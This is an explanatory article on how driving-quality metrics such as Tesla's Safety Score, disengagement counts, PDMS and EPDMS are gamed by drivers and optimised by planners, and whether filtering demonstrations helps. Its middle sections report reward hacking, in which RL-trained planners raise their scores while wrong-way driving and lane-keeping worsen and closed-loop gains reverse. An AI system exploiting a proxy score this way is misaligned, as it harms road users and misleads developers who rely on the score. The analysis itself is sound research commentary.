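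A driver who makes a smooth six-second lane change can fail the lane-keeping test. Every candidate path in that scene then gets full marks for lane keeping, including any that stay on the line for the whole four seconds. The planner therefore can't learn from that scene's lane-keeping labels to finish a lane change promptly.

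## What happens when drivers or planners adapt to the metric?

When drivers know a high score earns a reward, they can change how they drive to raise it. Developers also train planners directly on driving scores, which can change the planners' driving in ways the scores don't measure.

### Drivers and Tesla's Safety Score

In September 2021, Tesla began giving owners a Safety Score from 0 to 100 and used it to decide who could test its Full Self-Driving software. About 2,000 drivers had been testing it until then, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. Tesla North's *How Tesla’s Safety Score (Beta) is Calculated* (2021) reported that Tesla would judge applicants on seven days of driving. InsideEVs reported that the first owners to get the software needed a score of 100, and that those with 99, 98 and so on would follow.

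The original score had five factors: forward collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, unsafe following, and losing access to Autopilot for inattention. Tesla has since changed the list several times. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the formula for version 2.2, which first predicts the number of collisions per million miles (PCF) and then converts it to a score:

$$PCF = 0.572 \times 1.236^{B} \times 1.012^{T} \times 1.0027^{F} \times 1.323^{D} \times 1.032^{N} \times 1.024^{S} \times 1.012^{U}$$

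$$\text{Score} = 122.15 - 38.73 \times PCF$$

- $B$ (hard braking) is the percentage of braking time above 0.1 g that the car spends above 0.3 g, or about 2.9 m/s².
- $T$ (aggressive turning) is the same kind of percentage for sideways acceleration, with limits of 0.2 g and 0.4 g.
- $F$ (unsafe following) is the percentage of time with a headway under three seconds that the driver spends under one second. It counts only at 50 mph or more.
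- $D$ is 1 if the car shut off its driver assistance after three ignored warnings, and 0 otherwise.
- $N$, $S$ and $U$ cover driving late at night, speeding and driving without a seatbelt.

A driver with a zero for every factor scores 100. If 1% of her braking time is hard, she scores 94.8. If she never brakes hard but has an $F$ of 63%, where the formula caps it, she scores 95.9. An owner who wants a perfect score therefore gains more from eliminating a little hard braking than from giving up constant tailgating.

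Because $B$ is a ratio, she can also lower it by braking gently more often. Suppose she brakes for 100 seconds, two of them hard, and scores 88.3. If she spends another 100 seconds slowing at 0.2 g on empty roads, $B$ halves and her score rises to 94.8, although she still brakes hard for two seconds.

The formula also doesn't measure most of what makes a lane change undesirable. A driver can change lanes in 2.4 seconds without exceeding 0.4 g. If she ends up six metres ahead of another car at 100 km/h, she loses no points, because $F$ measures only the gap in front. If the other car is also a Tesla, its driver loses points until he drops back. Soon after the launch, Brooks Weisblat of the YouTube channel DragTimes filmed a test drive. InsideEVs reported that he lost no points for speeding, ignoring red lights or leaving his indicator off, but lost points for braking, turning and following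 other cars.

Yellow lights caused the clearest conflict between the score and good driving. An owner writing for CleanTechnica (2021) had been scoring 96 to 98, but scored 92 after braking hard for a yellow light. Teslarati reported that another owner lost points on 1 October 2021 for stopping at a light that changed quickly.

Suppose a driver is doing 50 km/h, 45 metres from the stop line, when the light turns yellow. If she takes a second to react and brakes at less than 0.3 g, she needs 47 metres to stop. If she keeps going, she reaches the line after 3.2 seconds, just after a three-second yellow has ended. So she must either brake harder, which lowers her score, or run the red light.

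Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* argued that such systems train people to fit an algorithm's criteria, which almost never makes them better drivers. The CleanTechnica writer found the factor scores useful for adjusting driver behaviour, but stopped prioritising a perfect score after a collision warning cut one trip's score to 62. Some owners surely left longer gaps and braked earlier. These accounts show what the score rewarded, but not how many owners changed their driving or whether the changes made them safer on balance.

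Tesla fitted the version 2.2 formula to more than 22 billion miles of driving. Hard braking therefore probably predicts collisions among drivers who brake normally, but it may predict them less well among drivers who avoid the brake pedal to get a score of 100.

Tesla later fixed part of the problem. Tesmanian reported that version 2.0 stopped counting hard braking when the car detects a yellow light. The exemption applies only if the car has a recent enough computer and a clear view of the light, so a driver whose cameras miss the light still loses points for braking hard.

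Version 3.0 instead gives drivers an incentive to use Full Self-Driving. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, every mile with the system engaged counts as 100 in the score on the app's main screen. An owner who scores 80 by hand and lets the system drive three quarters of her miles sees a 95, even if her own driving hasn't improved. The overall driving may be safer if the system drives better than she does, but the 100 is an assumed value that doesn't depend on how the system drove.

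Nothing in Tesla's descriptions or these press accounts indicates that the score was ever used to select training data. Tesla says it is meant to give drivers feedback, encourage safer driving and potentially lower insurance costs. But the case matters for data selection because recordings from drivers trying to raise their score may contain behaviour that the score encouraged. A developer who later filtered those recordings for gentle braking would keep the driver who ran the yellow light and discard the one who stopped. Li Auto's selection of its best 3% of drivers carries less of this risk, provided owners gain nothing from being selected.

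### Disengagement reports

California created a similar incentive for companies. For years, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements, the times the autonomous mode failed or the driver had to take over for safety. The companies also reported their mileage, so anyone could rank them by miles per disengagement.

A company can increase its miles per disengagement without improving its software by testing on easier roads. Suppose its cars drive 10,000 miles in a city centre with ten disengagements and 10,000 miles on motorways with one, an average of about 1,800 miles per disengagement. If it moves 8,000 of the city miles to motorways, the same software should average about 5,300.

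A company could also interpret "for safety" narrowly, or encourage its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting is the most worrying response because it lowers the disengagement count while increasing risk. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the counts are a poor sign of whether a car is ready for commercial service. The counts alone can't show how often companies acted on these incentives.

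The same pressure would affect a developer who trains on takeovers. If safety drivers hesitate to intervene, the training data will contain fewer corrections, and the remaining ones will start later.

### How a score becomes a training target

Developers use three main methods to optimise a planner for a score. One is reinforcement learning, in which the planner proposes several paths for a scene, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring paths more likely. Developers usually start with a planner already trained by imitation.

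Another method searches for a better path while the planner is in use, without retraining it. TOAD, one of the systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, draws 64 variations of a plan, keeps the eight with the best predicted scores, and draws 64 more around those. It repeats this for ten rounds.

The third method generates paths that nobody drove, scores them and trains the planner to imitate those that score above a threshold. Filtering also keeps examples above a threshold, but only from paths that people drove.

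Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, describe a planner of this kind called DriveSTA. For each recorded scene, they bend the human driver's path smoothly towards a different endpoint:

$$x_t = e_t + b(r_t)\,u, \qquad b(r) = 6r^5 - 15r^4 + 10r^3$$

Here $e_t$ is the recorded position, $u$ is the chosen offset in metres, and $r_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the plan. A program simulates thousands of such paths per scene and scores them with PDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark's composite score. A quarter of the paths use widely varied offsets, and the rest use offsets close to those that have already scored well. Rao and colleagues keep up to 32 paths per scene that score at least 95 out of 100 and pass further checks, including limits of 4 m/s² on lateral acceleration and 10 m/s³ on jerk.

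This produced 2.61 million training paths for 95,998 scenes. In 55% of these scenes, at least one of the new paths outscored the human driver. Almost all human paths that scored below 95 lost weighted points only for progress, so the better-scoring alternatives probably tend to cover more ground. Covering more ground is an improvement if the driver was dawdling. But a driver who slows down to let someone merge also loses progress, and a planner trained on the higher-scoring alternative learns to keep going.

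The method can also introduce lane changes. The search starts with sideways offsets of up to 3 metres and widens to 12 if it finds too few good paths. A 3.5-metre sideways move takes 3.5 seconds, and its peak acceleration of 1.65 m/s² and peak jerk of 4.9 m/s³ are well within the limits. Such a move could leave the car six metres ahead of another travelling at the same speed. PDMS does not account for the car behind, and none of the further checks that Rao and colleagues list measures that gap, although their route checks might reject some of these lane changes for other reasons.

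DriveSTA scored 95.1 on NAVSIM's main test set, where human drivers score about 94.6 according to Zhu and colleagues. The small differences between leading planners call for caution, because Rao and colleagues trained each configuration once and reported whichever saved version scored best on the test set. This is a mild case of regressional Goodhart, since picking the best of many results also selects for favourable noise.

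Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood to Utility*, use rankings more extensively. Their planner, QualiDrive, draws on a library of 262,144 paths. They scored every path in each of 103,288 training scenes, which produced about 27 billion scores. For each scene and broad intention, such as turning left, they arrange six versions of a path from lowest to highest score. The last version scores 33 points more than the first on average. The planner is trained to move from each version to the next, so it learns the direction in which the score rises.

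QualiDrive scored 92.7 on EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM metric, while the best earlier planner in the comparison scored 90.4. In one example, the human driver turned left cautiously behind another car, while QualiDrive chose a different path and scored 100. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that only the scoring program assessed whether that path was better, and they list independent safety judgements and tests with reactive traffic as future work.

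### What optimisation does to unscored behaviour

Zhu and colleagues studied how driving changes when developers optimise PDMS. They divide scoring into four steps. A controller follows the planned path in simulation, a program measures the resulting movement, each measurement becomes a subscore, and a formula combines the subscores. For a behaviour $D$ with subscore $c = h(D)$ and a total score $S = G(c_1, \ldots, c_K)$, the chain rule gives:

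$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial D} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial c}\, h'(D)$$

If the formula omits a behaviour, the first factor is zero. If the subscore is pass or fail, the second factor is zero except at the pass mark. In both cases, the behaviour can get worse without lowering the score.

To show that PDMS omits driving direction, the team took paths that followed the centre of the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They kept 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, in which both paths passed the collision and drivable-area tests, had identical comfort and time-to-collision scores, and made nearly the same progress. The shifted paths covered an average of 8.80 metres against the direction of traffic, yet PDMS, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by an average of only 0.000019 within pairs. If driving direction had been a gate, the shifted paths would have scored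 0.797 lower. Because the pairs were built to match in everything else, they are strong evidence that the score ignores direction, but they don't measure how often planners drive the wrong way.

The comfort test illustrates the problem with pass marks. Only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%) failed it. One of its six checks can never fail, because NAVSIM's motion model always gives a lateral acceleration of zero. The limits on how quickly the car rotates barely restrict a lane change at motorway speed. At 100 km/h, the abrupt three-second lane change from the earlier examples reaches only about a tenth of those limits.

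Very different plans can receive the same PDMS. The planner DiffusionDriveV2 generates 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, multiple candidates tied for the top PDMS, about 147 on average. Peak lateral acceleration within these tied groups ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s².

Zhu and colleagues then compared planners before and after optimisation. The table gives the changes, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns come from the closed-loop tests described below.

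| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Closed loop with controller | Closed loop with playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | −0.011 | −0.058 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.035 | −0.005 | −0.025 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | −0.001 | −0.012 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| DiffusionDrive | +0.029 | −0.009 | −0.020 | not tested | not tested |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.015 | +0.014 | +0.186 | +0.156 |
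| TOAD (search) | +0.001 | −0.003 | −0.008 | +0.073 | +0.093 |

All of these planners except TOAD, which used search, moved from imitation to reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802. Some of that fall may not reflect bad driving, since even a smooth six-second lane change can fail the lane-keeping test. The drop in direction compliance is smaller but harder to excuse. TOAD's PDMS gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

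Unscored behaviours don't always get worse when a developer optimises the score. NoRD's PDMS rose the most, and its direction compliance, lane keeping and steering steadiness all improved. It also started with the lowest score of the group, 0.738, so training had more ordinary mistakes to correct.

The team found a similar but milder effect on nuPlan, another benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised the overall score of Tang and colleagues' planner, Plan-R1, but it also raised the planner's average peak longitudinal jerk from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in tests where other traffic did not react. NAVSIM's comfort limit is 4.13 m/s³, so passengers might not notice the difference.

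### Gains that reverse in closed-loop tests

The simulated controller can also hide changes in the plans. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². The simulated car's average peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s², because the controller smoothed the plans as it followed them.

An open-loop test uses only one plan per scene, so Zhu and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests. In 288 scenes, each planner made a new plan every half second for four seconds, based on where the previous plan had taken the car. They ran two versions with the same scenes, traffic and scoring: one in which NAVSIM's controller followed the plans, and another, called playback, in which the simulated car moved exactly as planned.

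Reinforcement learning improved Qwen-Drive and both versions of ReCogDrive with the controller, but made all three worse with playback. Qwen-Drive's score rose from 0.697 to 0.834 with the controller and fell from 0.787 to 0.398 with playback. It left the road in 27 scenes instead of 66 with the controller, and in 111 instead of 26 with playback. NoRD and TOAD improved with both.

In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the plans from Qwen-Drive's optimised planner included slowing down between 0.5 and 1 second into the plan. But the next plan, made half a second later, usually raised the planned speed, by 2.2 m/s on average. The car kept accelerating even though each plan looked reasonable. In one scene, it went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

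A real car also has a controller, so the playback result doesn't mean these planners would crash on the road. A planner that works well with its controller isn't necessarily gaming the metric, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that training exploited the smoothing. They also chose scenes where another planner had failed, with traffic that did not react. Still, a developer who changes the controller can't assume the gains will remain.

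### When can optimising a proxy backfire?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and $J$ is the average reward it earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{proxy}(\pi') > J_{proxy}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{goal}(\pi') < J_{goal}(\pi)$$

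PDMS can be gamed whenever the goal treats wrong-way driving as a serious fault. A planner that uses an empty oncoming lane to make 1% more progress gets a higher score, even though its driving is worse.

Their main result is that almost every proxy is hackable if the planner can adopt any policy, including random mixtures. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies as the goal does, and trivial cases where the proxy or the goal rates every policy the same. This is because average reward depends linearly on how often each action occurs in each situation. If the proxy weights these frequencies differently from the goal, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other.

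With a finite set of policies, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of human paths, which limits what training can produce. But it can still choose among them in a vast number of ways, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is safe from hacking. Zhu and colleagues call the fixed set only a possible explanation for NoRD's results. Even if a proxy is hackable, training may never produce the harmful change that hacking requires.

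Developers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, such as human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and producing a policy that does worse on the true goal than the ordinary behaviour did.

In the traffic example, a program controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds mean shorter journeys. But when the program optimised speed, its cars held up traffic on the slip road. The cars behind them waited, while motorway traffic flowed quickly because nobody could merge.

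Their remedy is to limit how far the new policy moves from ordinary behaviour. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and goal under the ordinary policy $\pi_0$, and let $\Delta$ be the change in each from $\pi_0$ to the new policy, in standard deviations. Then:

$$\Delta_{goal} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left[\Delta_{proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\mu(x)^2}{\mu_0(x)} - 1$$

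$\mu(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ are the shares of time that the new policy and the ordinary policy spend on each combination $x$ of situation and action. The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the goal and an unrelated remainder. The square root is the most that the remainder can contribute to the proxy's rise.

If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by half a standard deviation, the goal must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations when $\chi^2$ is 0.25, but could fall by up to 0.125 when $\chi^2$ is 1. $\chi^2$ grows quickly when the planner does things more often than human drivers, who rarely do them. For example, if human drivers spend 0.01% of their time in an oncoming lane and the planner spends 1%, that difference alone adds about 1 to $\chi^2$. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise $\chi^2$ during training, and in their experiments this generally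 worked better than the more common penalty on differences in individual actions.

The bound also applies to filtering. Keeping a share $k$ of an archive gives $\chi^2 = 1/k - 1$, which is 0.11 if the developer keeps 90% and 32 if she keeps 3%. If the metric is normally distributed, the top 3% average 2.3 standard deviations above its mean. With a correlation of 0.8, that average would have to exceed 3.4 for the bound to guarantee any improvement in the goal. The bound describes the worst case, however. If the goal and metric are jointly normal, the selected 3% would average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on the goal. The developer has to check which case is closer to the truth, and the more data she discards, the less she can infer from the original correlation.

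### The case for optimising the score

Many of the gains from optimisation are real. Planners trained by imitation copy human speeding, but reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's compliance with speed limits from 0.980 to 0.996 and made it leave the drivable area less often. NoRD went from passing the collision and road tests in 82% of scenes to passing them in 92%. It also planned slightly slower and shorter paths, so its higher score did not come from rushing.

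DriveSTA also did well in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. Adding the stage that refines its paths towards high-scoring alternatives raised its average score over 345 episodes from 36.9 to 44.0, though results on the hardest episodes got slightly worse. That stage also added video information, which may explain part of the gain.

Scores that cover more aspects of driving can prevent some of the damage. When TOAD searched for the highest predicted PDMS, its top candidate's direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91 within one round. With a later objective that includes direction, compliance rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994 on original scenes. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the new objective may not explain the whole difference. A simple filter can also cover a known omission. DriveSTA rejected paths that went the wrong way, which PDMS does not do.

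Scores for consistency between successive plans show a similar contrast. QualiDrive, which trained on a score that includes consistency, reached 98.2 out of 100 on that term. Rao and colleagues used EPDMS to test DriveSTA models that had trained on the original PDMS terms, which don't include consistency. With more training data, the models' overall score on difficult scenes rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but their consistency score on the simulated continuations fell from 70.6 to 32.3.

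Replacing pass marks with graded scores helps only partly. When Zhu and colleagues tried three graded versions of the comfort score, DiffusionDriveV2 kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the original DiffusionDrive. The graded versions still measured the car's movement after the controller had smoothed it.

Developers can also penalise a planner for straying too far from human driving. TOAD similarly penalises departures from its starting plan. After ten rounds of search, the plans it used had a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the candidates with the highest predicted scores. But Qwen-Drive's training also rewarded staying close to the recorded human path, and it had the largest loss of any planner in the playback test. Its reward kept single plans near human ones, but the failure developed over a sequence of plans. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty covers the situations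 a policy gets into as well as its actions, so it could in principle penalise this kind of drift, but only if training includes closed-loop driving.

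## Does filtering by these metrics produce a better driver?

Filtering recordings is a milder use of a metric than training a planner to maximise it, but a filter can still fail to help. Developers may say that a filter works because it finds bad clips, or because a planner trained without those clips drives better. The first is much easier to test and doesn't imply the second. Most published experiments on driving data have dealt with repetition or coverage, and most experiments on removing bad demonstrations have used robot arms, so the evidence on removing bad driving is largely indirect.

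### Detection and benefit

A filter that is better at finding bad clips may not produce a better driver, because some faults do little harm. Suppose one filter finds 90% of the lane changes with slightly unsteady steering, and another finds only 40% of the cut-ins. The first is the better detector, but the second may improve the planner more because imitation learning mostly averages out unsteady steering. A filter can also find the bad clips but discard too many useful ones with them.

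*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) measured how well metrics detect flawed demonstrations separately from whether filtering by them improves the policy. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. Bedi ranked the demonstrations with each of seven metrics and trained a policy on each metric's top 60.

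The table gives detection as AUROC, the probability that a metric ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Metric | What it favours | AUROC | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | Late opening of the gripper | 0.80 | 13% |
| Ensemble | Smooth movement and late opening | 0.76 | 91% |
| Nearest neighbours | Similarity to individual clean demonstrations | 0.71 | 59% |
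| Trajectory alignment | Similarity to the average clean demonstration | 0.64 | 90% |
| Smoothness | Smooth movement | 0.45 | 63% |
| Isolation forest | Typical actions | 0.44 | 3% |
| Entropy | Actions that vary little | 0.28 | 78% |

A policy trained on all 80 demonstrations succeeded 3% of the time, and one trained on only the 16 clean ones succeeded 93% of the time. Filtering with the best detector produced the second-worst policy. According to Bedi, filtering by gripper timing kept defective demonstrations in which the bowl fell slightly later, and discarded some clean ones.

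A serious weakness of the experiment is that Bedi didn't train a policy on 60 random demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of each gain came from the metric. Only 16 demonstrations were clean, so even a perfect selection of 60 would include 44 defective ones and raise the clean share only from 20% to 27%. It is surprising that such a small change could raise success from 3% to 90%. The results for some metrics also varied widely between training runs.

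Detection scores can be misleading too. The defective recordings lasted 500 steps, while the clean ones ended after about 325. Five metrics separated the two groups perfectly before Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, but they did so largely by measuring length. Similarly, if most of the lane changes that graders labelled bad came from busy roads, a driving metric could get a good detection score by measuring traffic density.

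Bedi's other experiment with dropped objects is a fairer test because Bedi trained every policy on 150 demonstrations, so the unfiltered policy shows how well a random selection of the same size would do. Filtering by nearest neighbours, which detected the fault with an AUROC of 0.86, raised success from 36.0% to 48.0%, compared with 62.7% for clean data. Trajectory alignment detected the fault nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but filtering by it raised success to only 37.3%.

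Smoothness had an AUROC of 0.24, so it usually rated the defective demonstrations above the clean ones. The policy trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded 27.3% of the time, but three training runs are too few to show that the filter made the policy worse. A filter on jerk would likewise rate the smooth cut-in too highly.

### Experiments with driving data

*On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, an early study by Klingner, Müller and colleagues, shows why the quality of the demonstrations matters, although it tested no filter. The researchers trained planners on recordings of an expert program in the CARLA driving simulator. Increasing the data from about 100,000 images to 228,000 raised the driving score from 16.8 to 32.2 out of 100. The expert scored only 46.8 and often got stuck.

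The planner with the most data got stuck about five times as often as the one with the least, though the rate varied a lot between tests. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the planners learned this behaviour partly from the expert, and conclude that further progress requires better demonstrations.

The driving that best trains a planner can differ from the driving a passenger would prefer. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) also used an expert program in CARLA. The expert originally slowed early for pedestrians about to step into the road, even if a parked vehicle still hid them. The team adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then clearly visible. Planners trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, while the expert's own collision rate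 stayed the same.

Zimmerlin and colleagues think the planner learned more easily when its input showed the reason for braking. A filter for gentle braking would probably have selected the original recordings, which produced the worse planner. Similarly, a considerate driver may delay a lane change because of a car in her mirror. If the planner has only a front camera, its input doesn't show why she waited.

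The same team tested a filter that removes repetitive frames. It kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or the planned path's direction changed by more than 0.5 degrees. It also kept a random 14% of the rest, which left about half the data. The planner's score on the official CARLA leaderboard rose from 5.2 to 5.6 when the team trained it on the filtered data for twice as many passes.

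This is weak evidence of improvement, because identical planners can score more than one point apart on that leaderboard, and no planner was trained on a random half of the frames for comparison. The result does suggest that discarding half the data did little damage, at least as measured by the score.

But the score had a flaw. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty that grows with every infraction. Zimmerlin and colleagues express the expected score as

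$$DS(x) = 100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

where $x$ is the completed share of a route of $L$ kilometres, and $I$ is the average penalty factor per kilometre. For their planner on the validation routes, $L$ was 10.3 and $I$ about 0.43. By this formula, driving the whole route earns 0.02 points, while stopping after 1.2 kilometres earns 4.2. In tests on an unfamiliar town, making the planner stop early raised its actual score from 1.08 to 3.73 without improving its driving.

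The leaderboard planners also completed only about 11 or 12% of their routes, so the comparison of filtered and unfiltered data covers little driving. The team proposed multiplying the completed share by $I$ instead of $I^{xL}$, which removes the reward for stopping.

Two more recent studies compared their selections with random ones of equal size. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Data Necessary?*, divided the area around the car into a grid and counted how many recorded path points fell into each cell. They then chose clips that increased the entropy of these counts:

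$$H = -\sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\log\frac{N_i}{N}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of points in cell $i$, and $N$ is the total. $H$ is higher when the points are spread more evenly, so another clip of driving straight ahead adds little, while an unusual turn adds more. On nuPlan, a planner trained on all one million samples scored 84.2. When the method removed 40% of the samples, the planner scored 84.5, but when it removed 50%, the score fell to 79.1. The method did better than random removal throughout.

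Liu and colleagues deliberately used a small planner, with 300,000 parameters instead of 4.1 million, so a larger one may tolerate less pruning. Their metric also has no term for driving quality, so a swerve into rarely visited cells raises $H$ whether the driver was avoiding debris or looking at her phone.

Selecting clips by a plausible metric can also work worse than selecting them at random. Dimlioglu and colleagues started with a planner trained on 1,000 clips, which scored 72.0 on EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score. Adding 4,000 random clips raised the score to 80.4, and adding 4,000 chosen by the team's own method raised it to 84.3. Choosing the clips on which the planner was most uncertain raised it only to 73.5. Uncertainty is one of the terms in the scenario value that Xu and colleagues describe, so this result should concern developers who rely on uncertainty alone.

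Their experiments also allow an indirect comparison of filtered and unfiltered driving data. The 1,000 starting clips came from an unfiltered collection. On the same test set, a planner that started with only 460 clips from NAVSIM's filtered training set scored 84.0, 12 points more than the planner that started with the unfiltered clips. NAVSIM's filter drops scenes where the human driver scored badly, but we can't tell how much that contributed to the difference. The filter also drops easy scenes, and the test scenes came from the same kind of selection. Dimlioglu and colleagues also trained the two planners differently, leaving out the rule-based scores for the unfiltered collection.

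### Evidence from robot arms

Robotics researchers have tested the removal of poor demonstrations more directly. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE, a method that evaluates demonstrations by what happens when a robot imitates them. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it many times, and trains a small classifier to distinguish moments in successful attempts from moments in failed ones. It then discards the demonstrations that the classifier scores as too similar to failures and trains a new policy on the rest.

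Filtering raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4% in a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, and by almost 30 percentage points on average across four tasks with real robots. Every demonstration had succeeded, so the method removed techniques that worked for people but not for the robot, such as picking up a pen by the edge of its cap. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the filtered data with random subsets of equal size, but a smaller random set would rarely improve a policy this much.

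This is good evidence that filtering can help when it is based on the policy's own results. Applying it to driving requires a test of success, which is harder to define than whether a nut is on a peg. If success means changing lanes without a collision, squeezing into a six-metre gap usually counts, so the classifier would learn to keep the cut-ins. Driving failures are also rare. If a planner fails in one of every 1,000 simulated lane changes, the developer needs about 100,000 lane changes to collect 100 failures.

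Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, use only the recorded movement. They split the path of the robot's hand into frequencies and add up the power:

$$W = \sum_{\Omega}\sum_{d=1}^{3} |X_d(\Omega)|^2$$

$X_d(\Omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\Omega$ in direction $d$. The idea is that hesitant, shaky movements produce more high-frequency power, so the demonstrations with the lowest $W$ should be best.

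The team trained policies on the better half of each dataset. On tasks demonstrated by 15 non-experts, success rose by about 30 percentage points on average. Success rose by about 3 points on the same tasks in a standard dataset from six people of varying skill, where the unfiltered policies already succeeded about 90% of the time. In another test, five older adults taught a real robot to open a microwave. Discarding 40% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%, with 20 attempts per policy.

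It is less clear why the metric worked. By Parseval's theorem, adding the power at all frequencies gives the sum of the squared positions multiplied by the number of samples, so the formula as printed doesn't measure smoothness. Unless the team's code also adjusts for length and position, $W$ tends to be higher for longer recordings, and non-experts who make repeated attempts take longer. Recording length may be a useful sign of a poor demonstration, but it is the same shortcut that inflated the detection scores in Bedi's experiment.

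Sojib and colleagues also report that $W$ identifies high-quality demonstrations better than jerk or path length, judging by the average quality label of the demonstrations each metric would keep. They didn't train policies on data selected by jerk or path length, so they didn't test whether selecting by $W$ produces a better policy than selecting by either of those.

We expect a smaller gain in driving because the non-experts were learning to control an unfamiliar robot, while most drivers can already steer smoothly and almost always pass NAVSIM's comfort test. The drivers a developer most needs to exclude often control the car well and use that skill to take gaps that are too small.

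*Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) tested whether scoring each phase of a movement separately works better, since a fault often occurs in only one phase. The test covered three robot tasks, again keeping 60 of 80 demonstrations. The method divided each demonstration into approaching the object, descending, lifting and transporting, then scored each phase with the metric that had worked best for it. This was compared with using one metric for every phase and with using one metric for the whole recording.

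The phase-by-phase method was not the best of the three methods on any task. Its success rates on the three tasks averaged 86.0%, 78.0% and 22.7%, compared with 91.3%, 83.3% and 48.0% when one metric was used in every phase. Bedi explains that the dropped object affected only the lifting phase, and averaging the score for that phase with three irrelevant ones diluted it. If the scores have independent noise of equal size, averaging four of them leaves a quarter of the signal and half the noise, so the two groups are only half as well separated.

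Individual runs on the second task ranged from 0% to 100% under some filters, so the exact ranking is unreliable. However, averaging also dilutes faults in driving scores. If a driver signals far too late but checks, steers and finishes the lane change well, an average over the phases can hide the late signal. Setting a separate minimum for each phase, as the UN rules do, avoids this.

### What disappears with the discarded clips

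Deleting close calls also deletes recoveries, such as a driver steering back when a motorcycle appears in the next lane. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that non-expert demonstrations contain useful recoveries and cover more situations. Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE can reduce the range of situations covered, and recommend using it in the last stage of training, after the policy has learned from broader data.

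A filter for repetition mainly removes frames in which the car is waiting. Suppose a driver waits at a junction for 40 frames and moves off over the next four. The CARLA frame filter would keep all four moving frames but only five or six of the waiting ones, so the ratio of waiting to moving falls from 10:1 to about 1.4:1. A planner trained on the filtered data is therefore more likely to go when it can't see clearly whether the gap in traffic is large enough.

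Zimmerlin and colleagues found a related problem when they gave common target speeds less weight during training. The most common target speed was zero, which includes long waits at red lights but also stops for pedestrians and stop signs. An error on those frames counted about a sixteenth as much as an error at 16 m/s. Removing the weights raised the planner's score on short CARLA routes from 82 to 85, averaged over three training runs. The researchers think the weights had allowed the planner to ignore short but important periods of braking.

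Filters can also easily discard examples of yielding by mistake. Suppose a car merges 15 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 90 km/h. Her headway drops to 0.6 seconds, and she eases off to restore it. A rule that requires a one-second headway removes her clip, even though she drove considerately. The planner then has fewer examples of how to respond when someone cuts in.

A filter can remove unusual conditions from the data even if none of its rules mention them. If 2% of clips show heavy rain, and a filter discards 60% of those but only 10% of the others, heavy rain drops to 0.9% of the collection. The filter might do this because drivers brake differently in the rain, or because spray makes the tracking less accurate.

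A filter can also change the mix of drivers and places, which makes its benefit harder to interpret. When Dimlioglu and colleagues estimated the value of clips from four cities, those from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, while those from Pittsburgh helped more in larger quantities. Clips from Las Vegas helped least. A braking filter that discarded mostly Las Vegas clips could therefore improve the planner just by changing the mix of cities, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the filter had removed bad drivers.

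### Alternatives to deletion

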